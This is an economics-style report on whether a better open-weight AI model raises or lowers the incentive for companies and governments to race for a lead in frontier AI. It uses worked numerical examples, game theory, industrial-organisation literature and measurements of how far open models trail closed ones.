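# Do governments and companies want different things from a lead in frontier AI?

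## What is the question, and what is a utility function for a company or a state?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Governments are interested in the models for their own reasons, such as economic growth, military strength or fear of what a rival state might do. A lead in frontier AI is the difference in capability between one actor's best model and the best model that others can use. A company and a state may value that lead quite differently.

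The answer matters to a dispute about open models. An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. If companies and governments value a lead in the same way, a better open model should push both in roughly the same direction. If they don't, a single release could slow companies down and speed states up.

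In May 2024, Jessica Taylor posted *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024) on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality. She had seen people claim that open models feed a race among developers, and she guessed that they don't and, if anything, dampen it. A customer who can get an open model for free will pay a company only for what its closed model adds. In her simplified market, with one seller and identical customers, a better open model therefore reduced the reward for training a stronger closed model or left it unchanged. She listed many factors she had left out, including that open models might make closed ones easier to train, several sellers might compete, and a lab might release a model for prestige. She asked people who still disagreed to spell out their economic assumptions.

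One commenter agreed about profit but disagreed about national security. The commenter imagined a Chinese government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up, and so spends its money on other protections against a foreign breakthrough. If Chinese researchers then learned enough from a new open model to come close to the state of the art, the government would find it worthwhile to spend much more on AI research. Taylor objected that the same story would fit a company that had fallen behind. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the open model also makes the company's product less profitable, which matters little or not at all to a government. Taylor assumed that a company's revenue is proportional to the value of its own model minus the value of the best open one, and asked whether governments would have "a substantially different utility function". The commenter thought they might,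 since a government could believe that the first country to get far enough ahead of everyone else wins outright.

The Chinese example conflates the incentive to catch up with the incentive to get ahead. An open release makes catching up cheaper, which would tempt any laggard, whatever it wants. But the example doesn't explain why a state that has caught up should keep paying to get ahead when everyone else has the same open model. The reason has to come from what the state wants, which is what Taylor asked about.

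### Utility functions, and acting "as if"

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an actor's choices as seeking the highest expected number. The payoff of an outcome is what the actor gains or loses in it, measured by that function. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, multiply the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and add up the results:

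EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose an actor can choose between two research programmes. The cautious programme yields a certain six-month lead over the nearest rival. The risky programme yields a twelve-month lead with probability 0.4, and otherwise no lead. If the actor's payoff is proportional to its lead, at one unit per month, the expected payoff is 6 from the cautious programme and 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 from the risky one, so it chooses the cautious programme. A second actor gets a payoff of 1 from any lead of at least twelve months and 0 from anything shorter. Its expected payoff is 0 from the cautious programme and 0.4 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky programme. The two actors choose differently only because their utility functions have different shapes. Taylor's company is closer to the first actor, and the commenter's government, which wants a decisive lead, is closer to the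 second.

Doubling all of an actor's payoffs, or adding ten to each, doesn't change its choices, so a government's payoff of 10 can't be meaningfully compared with a company's payoff of 10. We can still ask how much money each would spend or how much risk it would take to get a lead, and how steeply its payoff rises as the lead grows.

A utility function for a company or a ministry describes the pattern of its choices; the organisation doesn't have one written down. A company can act as if it maximised profit even if its engineers care about science and its founder cares about fame. Large organisations contain factions that want different things, so how well such a description fits is an empirical question.

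Where it does fit, the description is good for predicting the direction of a response. An analyst can hold the function fixed, change one circumstance, such as the arrival of a better open model or a rise in chip prices, and work out whether the actor should now spend more or less. The description is much worse for inferring a motive from a single choice. A firm that pays for an enormous training run may be after profit, prestige or a decisive lead, and an observer can't tell which from the run alone. An analyst who is free to pick a new function after every observation can fit any behavior, so the fit has no predictive value. An event helps distinguish the motives if the candidate functions imply different responses to it, and the release of a strong open model looks like such an event.

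Beliefs complicate this further, because the formula contains probabilities as well as payoffs. Another participant in the 2024 discussion remarked that founders tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed. News that money will be hard to make might therefore take a long time to slow training, and in the meantime the push to stay ahead of open models would speed it up. Even if such founders want only profit, they would still race into a market that can't repay them, and an observer who assumed their beliefs were accurate would wrongly conclude that they wanted something else.

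### What makes it a race

In this report, "race" means that each actor gains by going faster because others may otherwise get there first. People often use the word to mean only that AI is advancing fast. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the difference with a room where champions play chess as hard as they like but all the prizes are for checkers, which isn't in an important sense a chess tournament. On this view, developers can go as fast as they can and say they are racing even when doing so isn't in their own selfish interest.

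In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers can each go fast or slow. If both go slow, each gets 3, and if both go fast, each gets 2. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both go fast, although both would prefer that both go slow.

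If the payoff for going fast alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a rushed system also endangers its maker, both going slow becomes an equilibrium, since a developer that broke away would drop from 3 to 2. Both going fast is still an equilibrium too, since a developer that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. Someone who saw only that both developers were going fast could not tell which game they were in, yet the two games need quite different remedies. In the altered game, it might be enough for each developer to trust that the other will slow down, but trust would not help in the original game because each would gain by betraying it.

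### Upgrading and entering

"Incentive to race" is also ambiguous. It can mean the upgrade incentive, which is the extra payoff from replacing one's current model with a better one, before subtracting the cost of doing so, or the entry decision, which is whether to train a frontier model at all. The entry decision depends on total payoff and total cost. The same open release can push the upgrade incentive and the entry decision in opposite directions.

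In this example, a company can either keep selling its current model or train a better one. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Best open model is weak | Best open model is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the present model | 50 | 5 |
| Earnings from the better model | 60 | 40 |
| Upgrade incentive | 10 | 35 |

While open models are weak, customers buy the company's current model, and a better one would earn little more. Once an open model nearly matches the current one, the company needs the better model to keep customers paying. If the upgrade costs 20, the company trains the better model in the right-hand column but not in the left-hand one, so the open release speeds up its development.

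A newcomer with no model compares the better model's earnings in the same table with earning nothing. If building everything from scratch costs 50, it gains 10 by entering when open models are weak and loses 10 when they are strong. Releasing a strong open model therefore keeps the newcomer out, even though it spurs the established company.

The established company can also leave the market. Suppose it also pays 25 a year for staff and buildings while it stays in business. Facing the strong open model, it loses 20 a year if it keeps its present model and 5 if it upgrades. It would rather upgrade than keep its present model, but it would rather close than do either. Anyone who measured only its incentive to upgrade would wrongly expect it to do much more training.

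The table depends on the assumption that customers are nearly satisfied with the present model until something free comes close to it. Taylor instead assumes that the company collects exactly the value it adds over the best open model. In that case, a stronger open model reduces both rows of earnings by the same amount, as long as it remains weaker than both closed models. The incentive to upgrade then stays the same, but entry still becomes less attractive.

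### How far open models trail closed ones

In all of these examples, the best open model sets the baseline. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, defines open models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A model is "fully open" if its developer also publishes the code, the data and the methods. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the potential benefits of open models to the freedom to inspect and alter the weights, which can lower the barrier to entry for many actors. AISI stresses that release is irreversible, because copies persist beyond the developer's control. A company selling a closed model therefore faces a baseline that can rise but not fall.

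The broadest measurement of how far open models trail the best models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average difference in capability was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, under which an open model caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

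One reason Epoch AI gives for thinking that its method understates the gap between open and closed models is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clear case of this when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 98.6% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 41.7% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, against 78.0%. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older.

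Epoch's other reason is that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. This may matter more to governments than to companies, because a company's sales depend on the models customers can buy, while a government worried about a rival's power would also have to count unreleased models.

On cyber tasks, the field that security agencies watch most closely, AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tests of particular skills. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that the result didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April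 2026. By October GLM-5.3 had become the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months. Since AISI and Epoch use different tests, the higher figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

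*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. About a week earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. The same article gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on a widely used index, against 65 for the leading closed model. Both reports can be right, because when the frontier moves quickly, a model three months behind can still be much less capable. What customers will pay for depends on the capability gap, while the time lag mainly affects how long a company can keep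 charging for that advantage.

Customers also consider cost. An open model's weights are free, but running it takes computing power. Even so, it can be far cheaper than buying access to a closed model. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it calculated $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek.

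## How does a better open model change what a company earns by going further?

In Taylor's market, which has one seller and identical customers, a better open model reduces the company's revenue. It reduces the company's gain from upgrading only once it overtakes the model the company already sells. Taylor derived both results algebraically, and most objections to them amount to dropping one of her assumptions.

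### Taylor's model

Write f(c) for what a model that cost c to train is worth to one customer for one day. The best open model cost x. It is free, so a customer who uses it gets f(x) a day. A company has trained a closed model at a higher cost y and charges a daily price p. The customer gets f(y) − p from the closed model, which beats the open one only if p is below f(y) − f(x). Taylor assumes that the company charges essentially that whole difference. With n customers over m days, its revenue is

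R(y) = nm(f(y) − f(x))

A better open model raises x, which reduces revenue. Taylor didn't find this surprising, since open content tends to reduce the value of intellectual property.

Now suppose the company could train a still better model at cost z. It would earn nm(f(z) − f(x)) from that model, so the upgrade adds

R(z) − R(y) = nm(f(z) − f(y))

The term f(x) appears in both revenues and cancels, so the open model's quality doesn't affect the company's incentive to upgrade as long as the open model is worse than the company's current one.

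For example, let f(c) = √c, where c is a model's cost in millions of dollars and f(c) is its value to a customer in dollars a day. Let nm be 100 million customer-days, such as a million customers for 100 days. The best open model cost $100 million, the company's present model cost $400 million, and the better model would cost another $900 million. A customer therefore gets $10 of value a day from the open model, $20 from the present closed model and $30 from the better one. The revenues below are in millions of dollars.

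| Cost of the best open model | Revenue from the present model | Revenue from the better model | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 225 throughout | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 100, then 625 from halfway | 500 | 1,250 | 750 |
| 625 throughout | 0 | 500 | 500 |

When the open model improves from 100 to 225, the company loses half its revenue, but the upgrade still adds 1,000 in revenue for a cost of 900. If the open model instead jumps to 625 halfway through, it is then worth $25 a day, and nobody will pay for the company's $20 model. Without the upgrade, the company earns 500 in the first half and nothing in the second. With it, the company earns 1,000 and then 250. The upgrade therefore adds only 750, which is less than its cost of 900.

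The cancellation fails here because revenue can't fall below zero. Once a company that hasn't upgraded has lost its customers, it has no more revenue to lose, but a company that has upgraded still loses revenue each time the open model improves.

Being overtaken by a little does little harm. If the open model jumped to 484 at the halfway point, the upgrade would bring exactly 900 and break even. Timing matters as well. If the jump to 625 comes after a share s of the period has passed, the gain is 500 + 500s, so the upgrade pays only if the company's present model stays ahead for more than 80% of the time. And the company has to decide before it knows what others will release. If it gives the halfway jump a probability of p, its expected gain is 1,000 − 250p, and it upgrades only if p is below 0.4. Fear of a strong open release can thus stop an upgrade even if the release never comes. (An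 open model could also make the upgrade cheaper, which helps most those who are furthest behind.)

### Less to lose and less to gain

After the halfway jump, a newcomer with no model and no closed rival would go ahead with the better model, because it would earn 1,250 at a cost of 900. The established company would not, because it can earn 500 without doing anything.

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) made this argument about inventions that cut production costs. A monopolist that earns P before the invention and P′ afterwards gains only P′ − P. An inventor who earned nothing before and can charge a competitive industry for using the invention gains all of P′ if the cost reduction is large enough. Economists call this the replacement effect because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had.

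A better open model weakens the replacement effect by reducing P, what the company earns from its present model. But it also reduces P′, what the company would earn from a better one, which is the harm that the economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed to competition. In Taylor's market, P and P′ both fall by 500 when the open model improves from 100 to 225.

This result doesn't seem to depend on customers being identical. Greenstein and Ramey (1998), in *Market-Structure, Innovation and Vertical Product Differentiation*, model a market where customers agree about which product is better but differ in how much they will pay for quality. A new, better product brings the same gain to a monopolist that owns the old product as to an innovator that faces perfect competition from it. This holds if no entrant can threaten the monopolist and it would keep selling some of the old product alongside the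 new one. An open release that matches a company's present model would move the company from the monopolist's position to roughly the innovator's, so its gain from going further should stay about the same.

Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, show that the result also holds when every customer already buys something. They also discuss a case in which a single rival owns the old product. The innovator can then gain more than under perfect competition, because the rival keeps its price above cost. An open release that made the rival's product free would remove that advantage. In this setting, open models reduce a challenger's incentive to develop something better but don't change a secure incumbent's.

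### If the price isn't the whole gap

Taylor's company collects everything its model adds over the open one, but large customers may bargain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that negotiates an access fee with each business customer and may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. The same reasoning applies to capability. If Taylor's company could keep only 60% of what its model adds, the upgrade would bring in 600 whether the open model had cost 100 or 225. The open model would still make no difference, but the upgrade wouldn't cover its cost.

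Customers may also find it costly to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which a business that uses one family of AI models learns to adapt that family more cheaply. Some of this experience is useless with a competitor's model, so a developer may charge little at first to help customers build it up. The paper treats the quality of the AI models as fixed and so doesn't cover upgrades, but we can add a switching cost to the worked example. Suppose that moving to an open model costs each customer the equivalent of $5 a day. After the halfway jump, the company's present model still earns nothing, but the better one earns $10 a day from each customer instead of $5. Over the whole period the upgrade again brings 1,000, and the company goes ahead with it.

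Services that a company sells alongside its model don't necessarily have this effect. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the current competitive pressure mainly on the model itself, which is one part of a broader bundle of services. If those services work just as well with an open model, the company can run the open model itself and charge for the services. It then earns income without upgrading, so the gain from upgrading is back to 750.

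Some evidence suggests that customers don't leave as readily as Taylor's would. *State of AI* (2026) analyses usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Across those models, a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5–0.7% more usage, and closed models kept the high-value tasks. But I wouldn't use that figure to make predictions, because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. It therefore can't show how many customers would leave if one model's price rose.

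### The shape of the payoff

All of this assumes that a company's payoff is proportional to its lead. The following rule for other payoffs is this report's own derivation, not Taylor's. Let q be the value of the company's model to a customer and b the value of the best open model, so that the lead is L = q − b. Let the payoff be u(L), which rises with the lead. A small improvement in the company's model is worth u′(L), the slope of the payoff at the present lead. When the open model improves, b rises, the lead shrinks, and the value of that small improvement changes at the rate

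d/db u′(q − b) = −u″(q − b)

Here u″ is the curvature of the payoff, so a better open model leaves the value of going further unchanged if the payoff is linear (u″ = 0), raises it if the payoff flattens as the lead grows (concave, u″ < 0) and lowers it if the payoff steepens (convex, u″ > 0).

In the worked example, when the open model is at 100, the company leads by 10 with its present model and would lead by 20 with the better one. When the open model is at 225, those leads shrink to 5 and 15.

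| Payoff from a lead L | Gain from upgrading, leads of 10 and 20 | Gain from upgrading, leads of 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 10 |
| √L | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| L² | 300 | 200 |

Each payoff has its own scale, so payoffs can only be compared within a row. Under the square root, each extra bit of lead is worth less than the one before, so the company gains more from going further once the open release has shrunk its lead. Under the square, each extra bit is worth more than the one before, so the smaller lead reduces that gain. The total payoff falls in every row, so a newcomer has less reason to enter whatever the curvature.

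In Taylor's model, a company earns no revenue while it is behind the open model, and its revenue rises linearly with its lead once it is ahead. The payoff therefore also has a convex bend at the point where the company is level with the open model, which is why the halfway jump reduced the gain from upgrading.

Diminishing returns to training change the shape of f, which links cost to value, and they affect whether an upgrade is worth its price, but f(x) still cancels. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) derives diminishing returns from customers who each pay only for a model that meets their minimum quality. Suppose an open model takes every customer whose minimum it meets, and the closed seller charges the rest a fixed fee. An upgrade then attracts the customers whose minimum lies between the quality of the old closed model and that of the new one, and their number doesn't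 depend on the open model.

A better open model can give a company that is ahead more reason to improve its own model, and a company that is behind less reason. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a standard logit model of demand, in which the better model gets a larger share of customers but not all of them, because tastes differ. With two models at fixed prices, a company's share follows an S-shaped curve as its model improves, growing steeper until the two models are equal and then flattening. For example, if a lead of 10 gives a company 73% of the market and a lead of 20 gives it 88%, extending its lead from 10 to 20 gains it 15 percentage points. If a better open model reduces those leads to 5 and 15, the same upgrade raises its share from 62% to 82%, a gain of about 20 points. A company that cuts its gap from 20 to 10 also gains 15 points, but if the open model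 first pulls ahead by another 5, the same upgrade gains it only about 11.

Prices are weak evidence of convexity. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that the same improvement in a model's intelligence goes with a larger price increase at the top of the range. But prices would also follow this pattern under Taylor's assumptions, under which customers pay only for quality beyond what they can get free. Higher running costs at the top could produce it too.

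The participants in the 2024 discussion came close to this rule. One imagined a lab that wants profit but would rather not advance the frontier as fast as possible. Such a lab might stay slightly ahead of the best open model and speed up whenever that model improved. Another participant replied that a penalty proportional to the lead only scales the revenue down, and the first agreed that the argument needed a nonlinearity. A penalty that grows faster than the lead provides one. Suppose the lab's payoff is L − L²/50, where L is its lead. An upgrade that raises the lead from 10 to 20 is then worth 4. If a better open model reduces both leads by 5, the same upgrade raises the lead from 5 to 15 and is worth 6.

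### Innovating to escape competition

In a well-known economic model, competition speeds up research at some firms and slows it down at others. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) considers industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. A firm that is a step ahead earns a profit, and the firm behind it earns nothing. Level firms each earn between zero and half of the leader's profit, depending on how well they avoid undercutting each other. Tougher competition lowers what level firms earn but doesn't change the leader's profit, so a level firm gains more by pulling ahead and does more research.

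Harder competition, by contrast, gives a laggard less reason to innovate. It earns nothing while it is behind, and success only brings it level with the leader, which is worth less when level firms compete hard. Under the model's formulas, if π is 0.5 and nobody can copy a leader for free, moving from the least competition to the most raises a level firm's rate of innovation from 0.71 to 1 and lowers a laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41.

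The escape effect requires competition to reduce a firm's current earnings by more than it reduces what the firm would earn after innovating. Taylor's open model reduces both equally, so her company gains no more from innovating than it did before. An open release would produce the effect if it mostly took customers from the present model and hardly affected sales of the better one, as happens under a concave payoff. But open models keep improving, and if they soon catch up with the better model too, the company would earn less from innovating and have less reason to do it.

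Aghion and colleagues tested their model on the patents of 311 listed British firms between 1973 and 1994, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They took thinner profit margins to mean more competition. Innovation rose with competition up to about the level in the median industry, then fell. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and antitrust rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused. It was steeper in industries whose firms were close to each other in technology, as the model predicts.

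Later evidence is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, report a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. They judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, with more positive findings than negative ones overall. Both had worked on the 2005 paper or its forerunners. The evidence is a reason to take the escape effect seriously. But the British reforms affected industries such as brewing, steel and textiles, where rivals charge for their products, so the evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effect when the rival product is free.

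### Several closed companies

With several sellers, a customer's best alternative may be another closed model. Suppose a rival sells a model worth $18 a day and would cut its price to zero rather than lose customers. Taylor's company can then charge only $2 for a model worth $20, whether the open model is worth $10 or $15. But if the rival charges $8, its customers come out $10 ahead, the same as they would with the open model. If the open model then improves to $15, the rival has to cut its price to $3, and Taylor's company has to cut its own from $10 to $5.

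Taylor argued that two companies with equal models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, reducing their incentive to train models. She thought that real companies avoid this partly by specialising, which gives each a small monopoly in its niche. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* adds that companies have limited computing power for serving customers, so none of them can take the whole market by cutting its price. Competition can still make extra capability less rewarding. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI's energy use with two developers who choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. As both scale up, extra capability can add less revenue. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the share of computing power that each lab devotes to research can fall as more labs join.

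The strongest counterargument is pre-emption, which the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described in 1982. As Moresi and Schwartz explain, a secure monopolist compares its profit after innovating with its current monopoly profit. A threatened monopolist has more to gain from innovating, because its profit would fall if an entrant innovated instead.

In the worked example, suppose that a rival will train the $30 model if the company doesn't. The company's $20 model would then earn nothing, so the upgrade is worth the full 2,000 to it instead of 1,000. With the open model at 225, the upgrade is worth 1,500. The threat of entry strengthens the company's incentive to upgrade. But it also means that a better open model weakens that incentive at once, without having to overtake anything, because the open model reduces the total revenue that the company is upgrading to protect.

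### Survival, confidence and prestige

A company may need to stay ahead of open models to survive. Suppose that after the halfway jump, a company that hadn't upgraded would close and lose a further 400 in later profits. Upgrading would then be worth 750 + 400 = 1,150, more than the 1,000 it was worth before the open model improved, so the release would speed the company up. The 400 is the weakest assumption, because those later profits also depend on staying ahead of open models, and an owner who has just seen one overtake the company's product has reason to expect lower profits.

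Managers may see it differently, since they lose their jobs if the firm fails. Aghion and colleagues discuss an older theory in which managers care about keeping the firm afloat rather than profit as such, so competition makes them work harder to avoid bankruptcy. The effect disappears if they care enough about money. In an earlier version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and British patent data fitted the prediction. The Spanish study that Griffith and Van Reenen describe explains its positive result similarly: a firm that has fallen behind innovates because it would otherwise have to leave the market.

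Overconfident founders pose only a limited problem for Taylor's conclusion. Suppose a founder believes that the $30 model will be worth $35. This founder expects the upgrade to bring in 1,500 before the open model improves and 1,250 after the halfway jump. Both figures exceed the cost of 900, so the founder goes ahead where a realist would stop. But the release still reduces the expected gain by 250, just as it does for the realist. This kind of overconfidence delays the slowdown, but a speed-up would require the founder to become more optimistic because the open model improved, perhaps by taking it as proof that better models are within reach.

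Prestige can reverse the effect. Another participant in the 2024 discussion described Alice, who has the best open model and wants to keep that position, even though she would like AI progress to slow down. When Bob releases a great open model, she brings out her next one sooner. She values a rank that she either has or doesn't have. The same would be true of a closed company that wanted to be known for beating every open model. In the worked example, the company already has that distinction when the best open model is at 225, so upgrading wouldn't add to its prestige. At 625, it has lost the distinction and can regain it with the better model. If the open model had cost more than 900, neither closed model would beat it, and prestige would give the company no reason to train the better one.

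## Would a government that wants prosperity for its citizens value a lead differently?

If Taylor's assumptions hold, a government that cares only about its citizens' prosperity puts the same value on a lead as her company does. The following derivation is this report's own; Taylor only raised the question. Suppose the company's n customers are the country's citizens. With nothing but the open model, they get a total benefit of nm f(x) over m days. If the government trains a better model and lets everyone use it for free, they get nm f(y). The government's gain is therefore

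nm f(y) − nm f(x) = nm(f(y) − f(x))

This is also the revenue the company would earn from the same model. The only difference is that the citizens keep the money.

The government and the company also value upgrades equally. In the worked example, the open model's jump at the halfway point cuts the government's gain from upgrading to 750, as it did the company's, because citizens would have switched to the $25 open model for the second half anyway. That gain is less than the 900 the upgrade costs, so the government wouldn't pay for it either.

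The government doesn't need to train the model itself, because if citizens own the company, whatever customers pay stays in the country. But if a foreign company charges customers $10 a day for a model worth $20 a day to each of them, they end up no better off than with a free open model worth $10, and $1,000 a day goes abroad. A national model of the same quality would save the country that $1,000 without giving anyone a more capable model. A better open model would also reduce this saving, since the foreign company would have to cut its price.

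The equality holds only if the company collects the whole gap, it trains models as cheaply as the government would, taxes cost the country only the money they raise, nobody except the user benefits, and the open model stays available. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes only how much the government will spend. Suppose half the customers value the better model's extra quality at $15 a day and half at $5. A company that must set one price does best to charge $15 more and lose the customers who value it at $5. The upgrade then brings in $750, less than its $900 cost, so the company would refuse it. The government would pay for it, because supplying the model free would give citizens the full $1,000 of value. But if each dollar of tax costs the economy another 20 cents, the upgrade really costs $1,080 and the government would refuse as well. In both cases, a better open model still pushes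 the company and the government in the same direction.

### Profits from abroad

A company and its government can value a lead equally even when some customers are foreign. If the company charges foreign customers the full value its model adds over the open model, they gain nothing, and all the benefit goes to the company's home country as profit. The two valuations differ once customers keep part of the gain. Suppose the upgrade adds 1,000 in value for customers at home and 1,000 for an equal number abroad, and the company collects 60% of the total. The company earns 1,200. Its government counts the full 1,000 at home plus 600 in profit from abroad, or 1,600. A government that also cared about foreigners would count 2,000.

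Foreign profits also give a government a reason to subsidise research. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, model this as a game in which governments first set subsidies, then companies choose how much research to do and, finally, how much to sell. A subsidy makes it credible that the home company will do more research and sell more, so its foreign rival does less of both. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, but the profit taken from the rival is a gain for the country.

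The paper's argument also covers export subsidies, where the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose two companies from different countries sell to a third country, where the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. Production costs nothing, and each company chooses its sales taking the other's as given. Without subsidies, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one government pays its company 3 per unit, that company sells 6 units and its rival sells 3, at a price of 3. If both governments pay this subsidy, each company sells 5 units at a price of 2. The table shows one country's profit minus the cost of its subsidy.

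| | Other government pays nothing | Other government subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | 16 | 9 |
| Subsidise | 18 | 10 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whether or not the other does, but when both subsidise, each gets 10 instead of 16. So governments can race even if they want only prosperity and don't care about beating anyone. The third country's customers gain from the lower price, but neither government counts that gain.

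A better open model weakens this motive because it leaves less profit to win. Suppose a national and a foreign company could each train the $30 model, a subsidy decides which of them does, and the winner takes a foreign market of 100 million customer-days. The prize is 2,000 if the open model cost 100, 1,500 if it cost 225, and 500 if it cost 625. If the open model is as good as the $30 model, the prize is zero. The open model therefore weakens the motive even while it is worse than the $30 model, as it does for the company that upgrades to keep a rival out.

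*Research Joint Ventures, Licensing, and Industrial Policy* revisits Spencer and Brander's argument but lets companies license their inventions and pool their research. The companies do both, and the strategic benefit of research disappears. An open release resembles a free licence for everyone, except that customers get the profits.

Companies may still profit from selling what people need to run the models. South Korea is home to Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three biggest makers of memory chips, and a good free model could increase demand for their chips. But that is a reason to subsidise chips rather than a lead in AI models, because it doesn't matter to a chip maker who trained the model.

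### Benefits to other industries

Training a model can also help companies that never pay for it. Engineers change jobs and take what they learned with them. In the worked example, suppose other industries gain lessons worth 200 from the better model's development. After the halfway jump, the upgrade is worth 950 to the government but still only 750 to the company, so only the government would pay the 900. If the lessons come from doing the training, a better open model needn't reduce them.

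A factory whose robots work better with a good model gains no matter who trained the model. If an open model would serve the factory equally well, that gain is not a reason to build a national one. A government should add to f(y) − f(x) only what the country learns by making the model.

### Fear of losing access

So far, the open model has always been available. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and compares AI to military aircraft. A country that buys foreign aircraft but can't design and build its own always relies on a foreign partner, and one that uses another nation's airfields may lose access to them. The paper's model is qualitative and doesn't estimate how likely a cutoff is.

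The motive is simple to formalise. If the open model is unavailable with probability p, citizens can expect only (1 − p)f(x) from it. A better national model is then worth

f(y) − (1 − p)f(x) = (f(y) − f(x)) + p f(x)

per citizen per day. With f(y) = 20, f(x) = 10 and p = 0.2, that is 12 instead of 10. The extra 2 is the value of insurance against losing the open model.

If the open model matches or overtakes the national one, citizens use the national model only when they lose the open one, so the national model is worth p f(y).

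| Open model's value | Taylor's company can charge | National model is worth, if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 4 |

A better open model still makes the national model less valuable, but never worthless, so a government may keep paying for a model that no company could sell.

The risk of losing the open model is a much better argument for having a model than for having the best one. After the halfway jump, a 20% chance of losing the open model raises the government's gain from upgrading by only 50, to 800, which is still less than the cost. The upgrade would pay only if the chance were at least 60%. A country that has no model, and can't train one better than the $25 open model, would do best to spend just 100 on a $10 model, which would be worth 200 as insurance. A $20 model would be worth 400 but would also cost 400.

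A serious objection to this is that release is irreversible, so a country keeps whatever weights it has already downloaded. A supplier can withhold only the next version.

Suppose citizens already hold an open model worth $10 and expect a $15 successor, with a 0.2 probability that they won't get it. If they don't, they still have the old model, so a $20 national model adds 20 − (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10) = $6. Without saved copies it would add $8, of which $5 comes from the lead alone and $3 is insurance. Saved copies reduce the insurance value by two-thirds, to $1. They protect less the longer a cutoff lasts, because the successors keep improving, although the country can train its copies further. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, which a Japanese government programme partly funded, turned out to be built on DeepSeek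 V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

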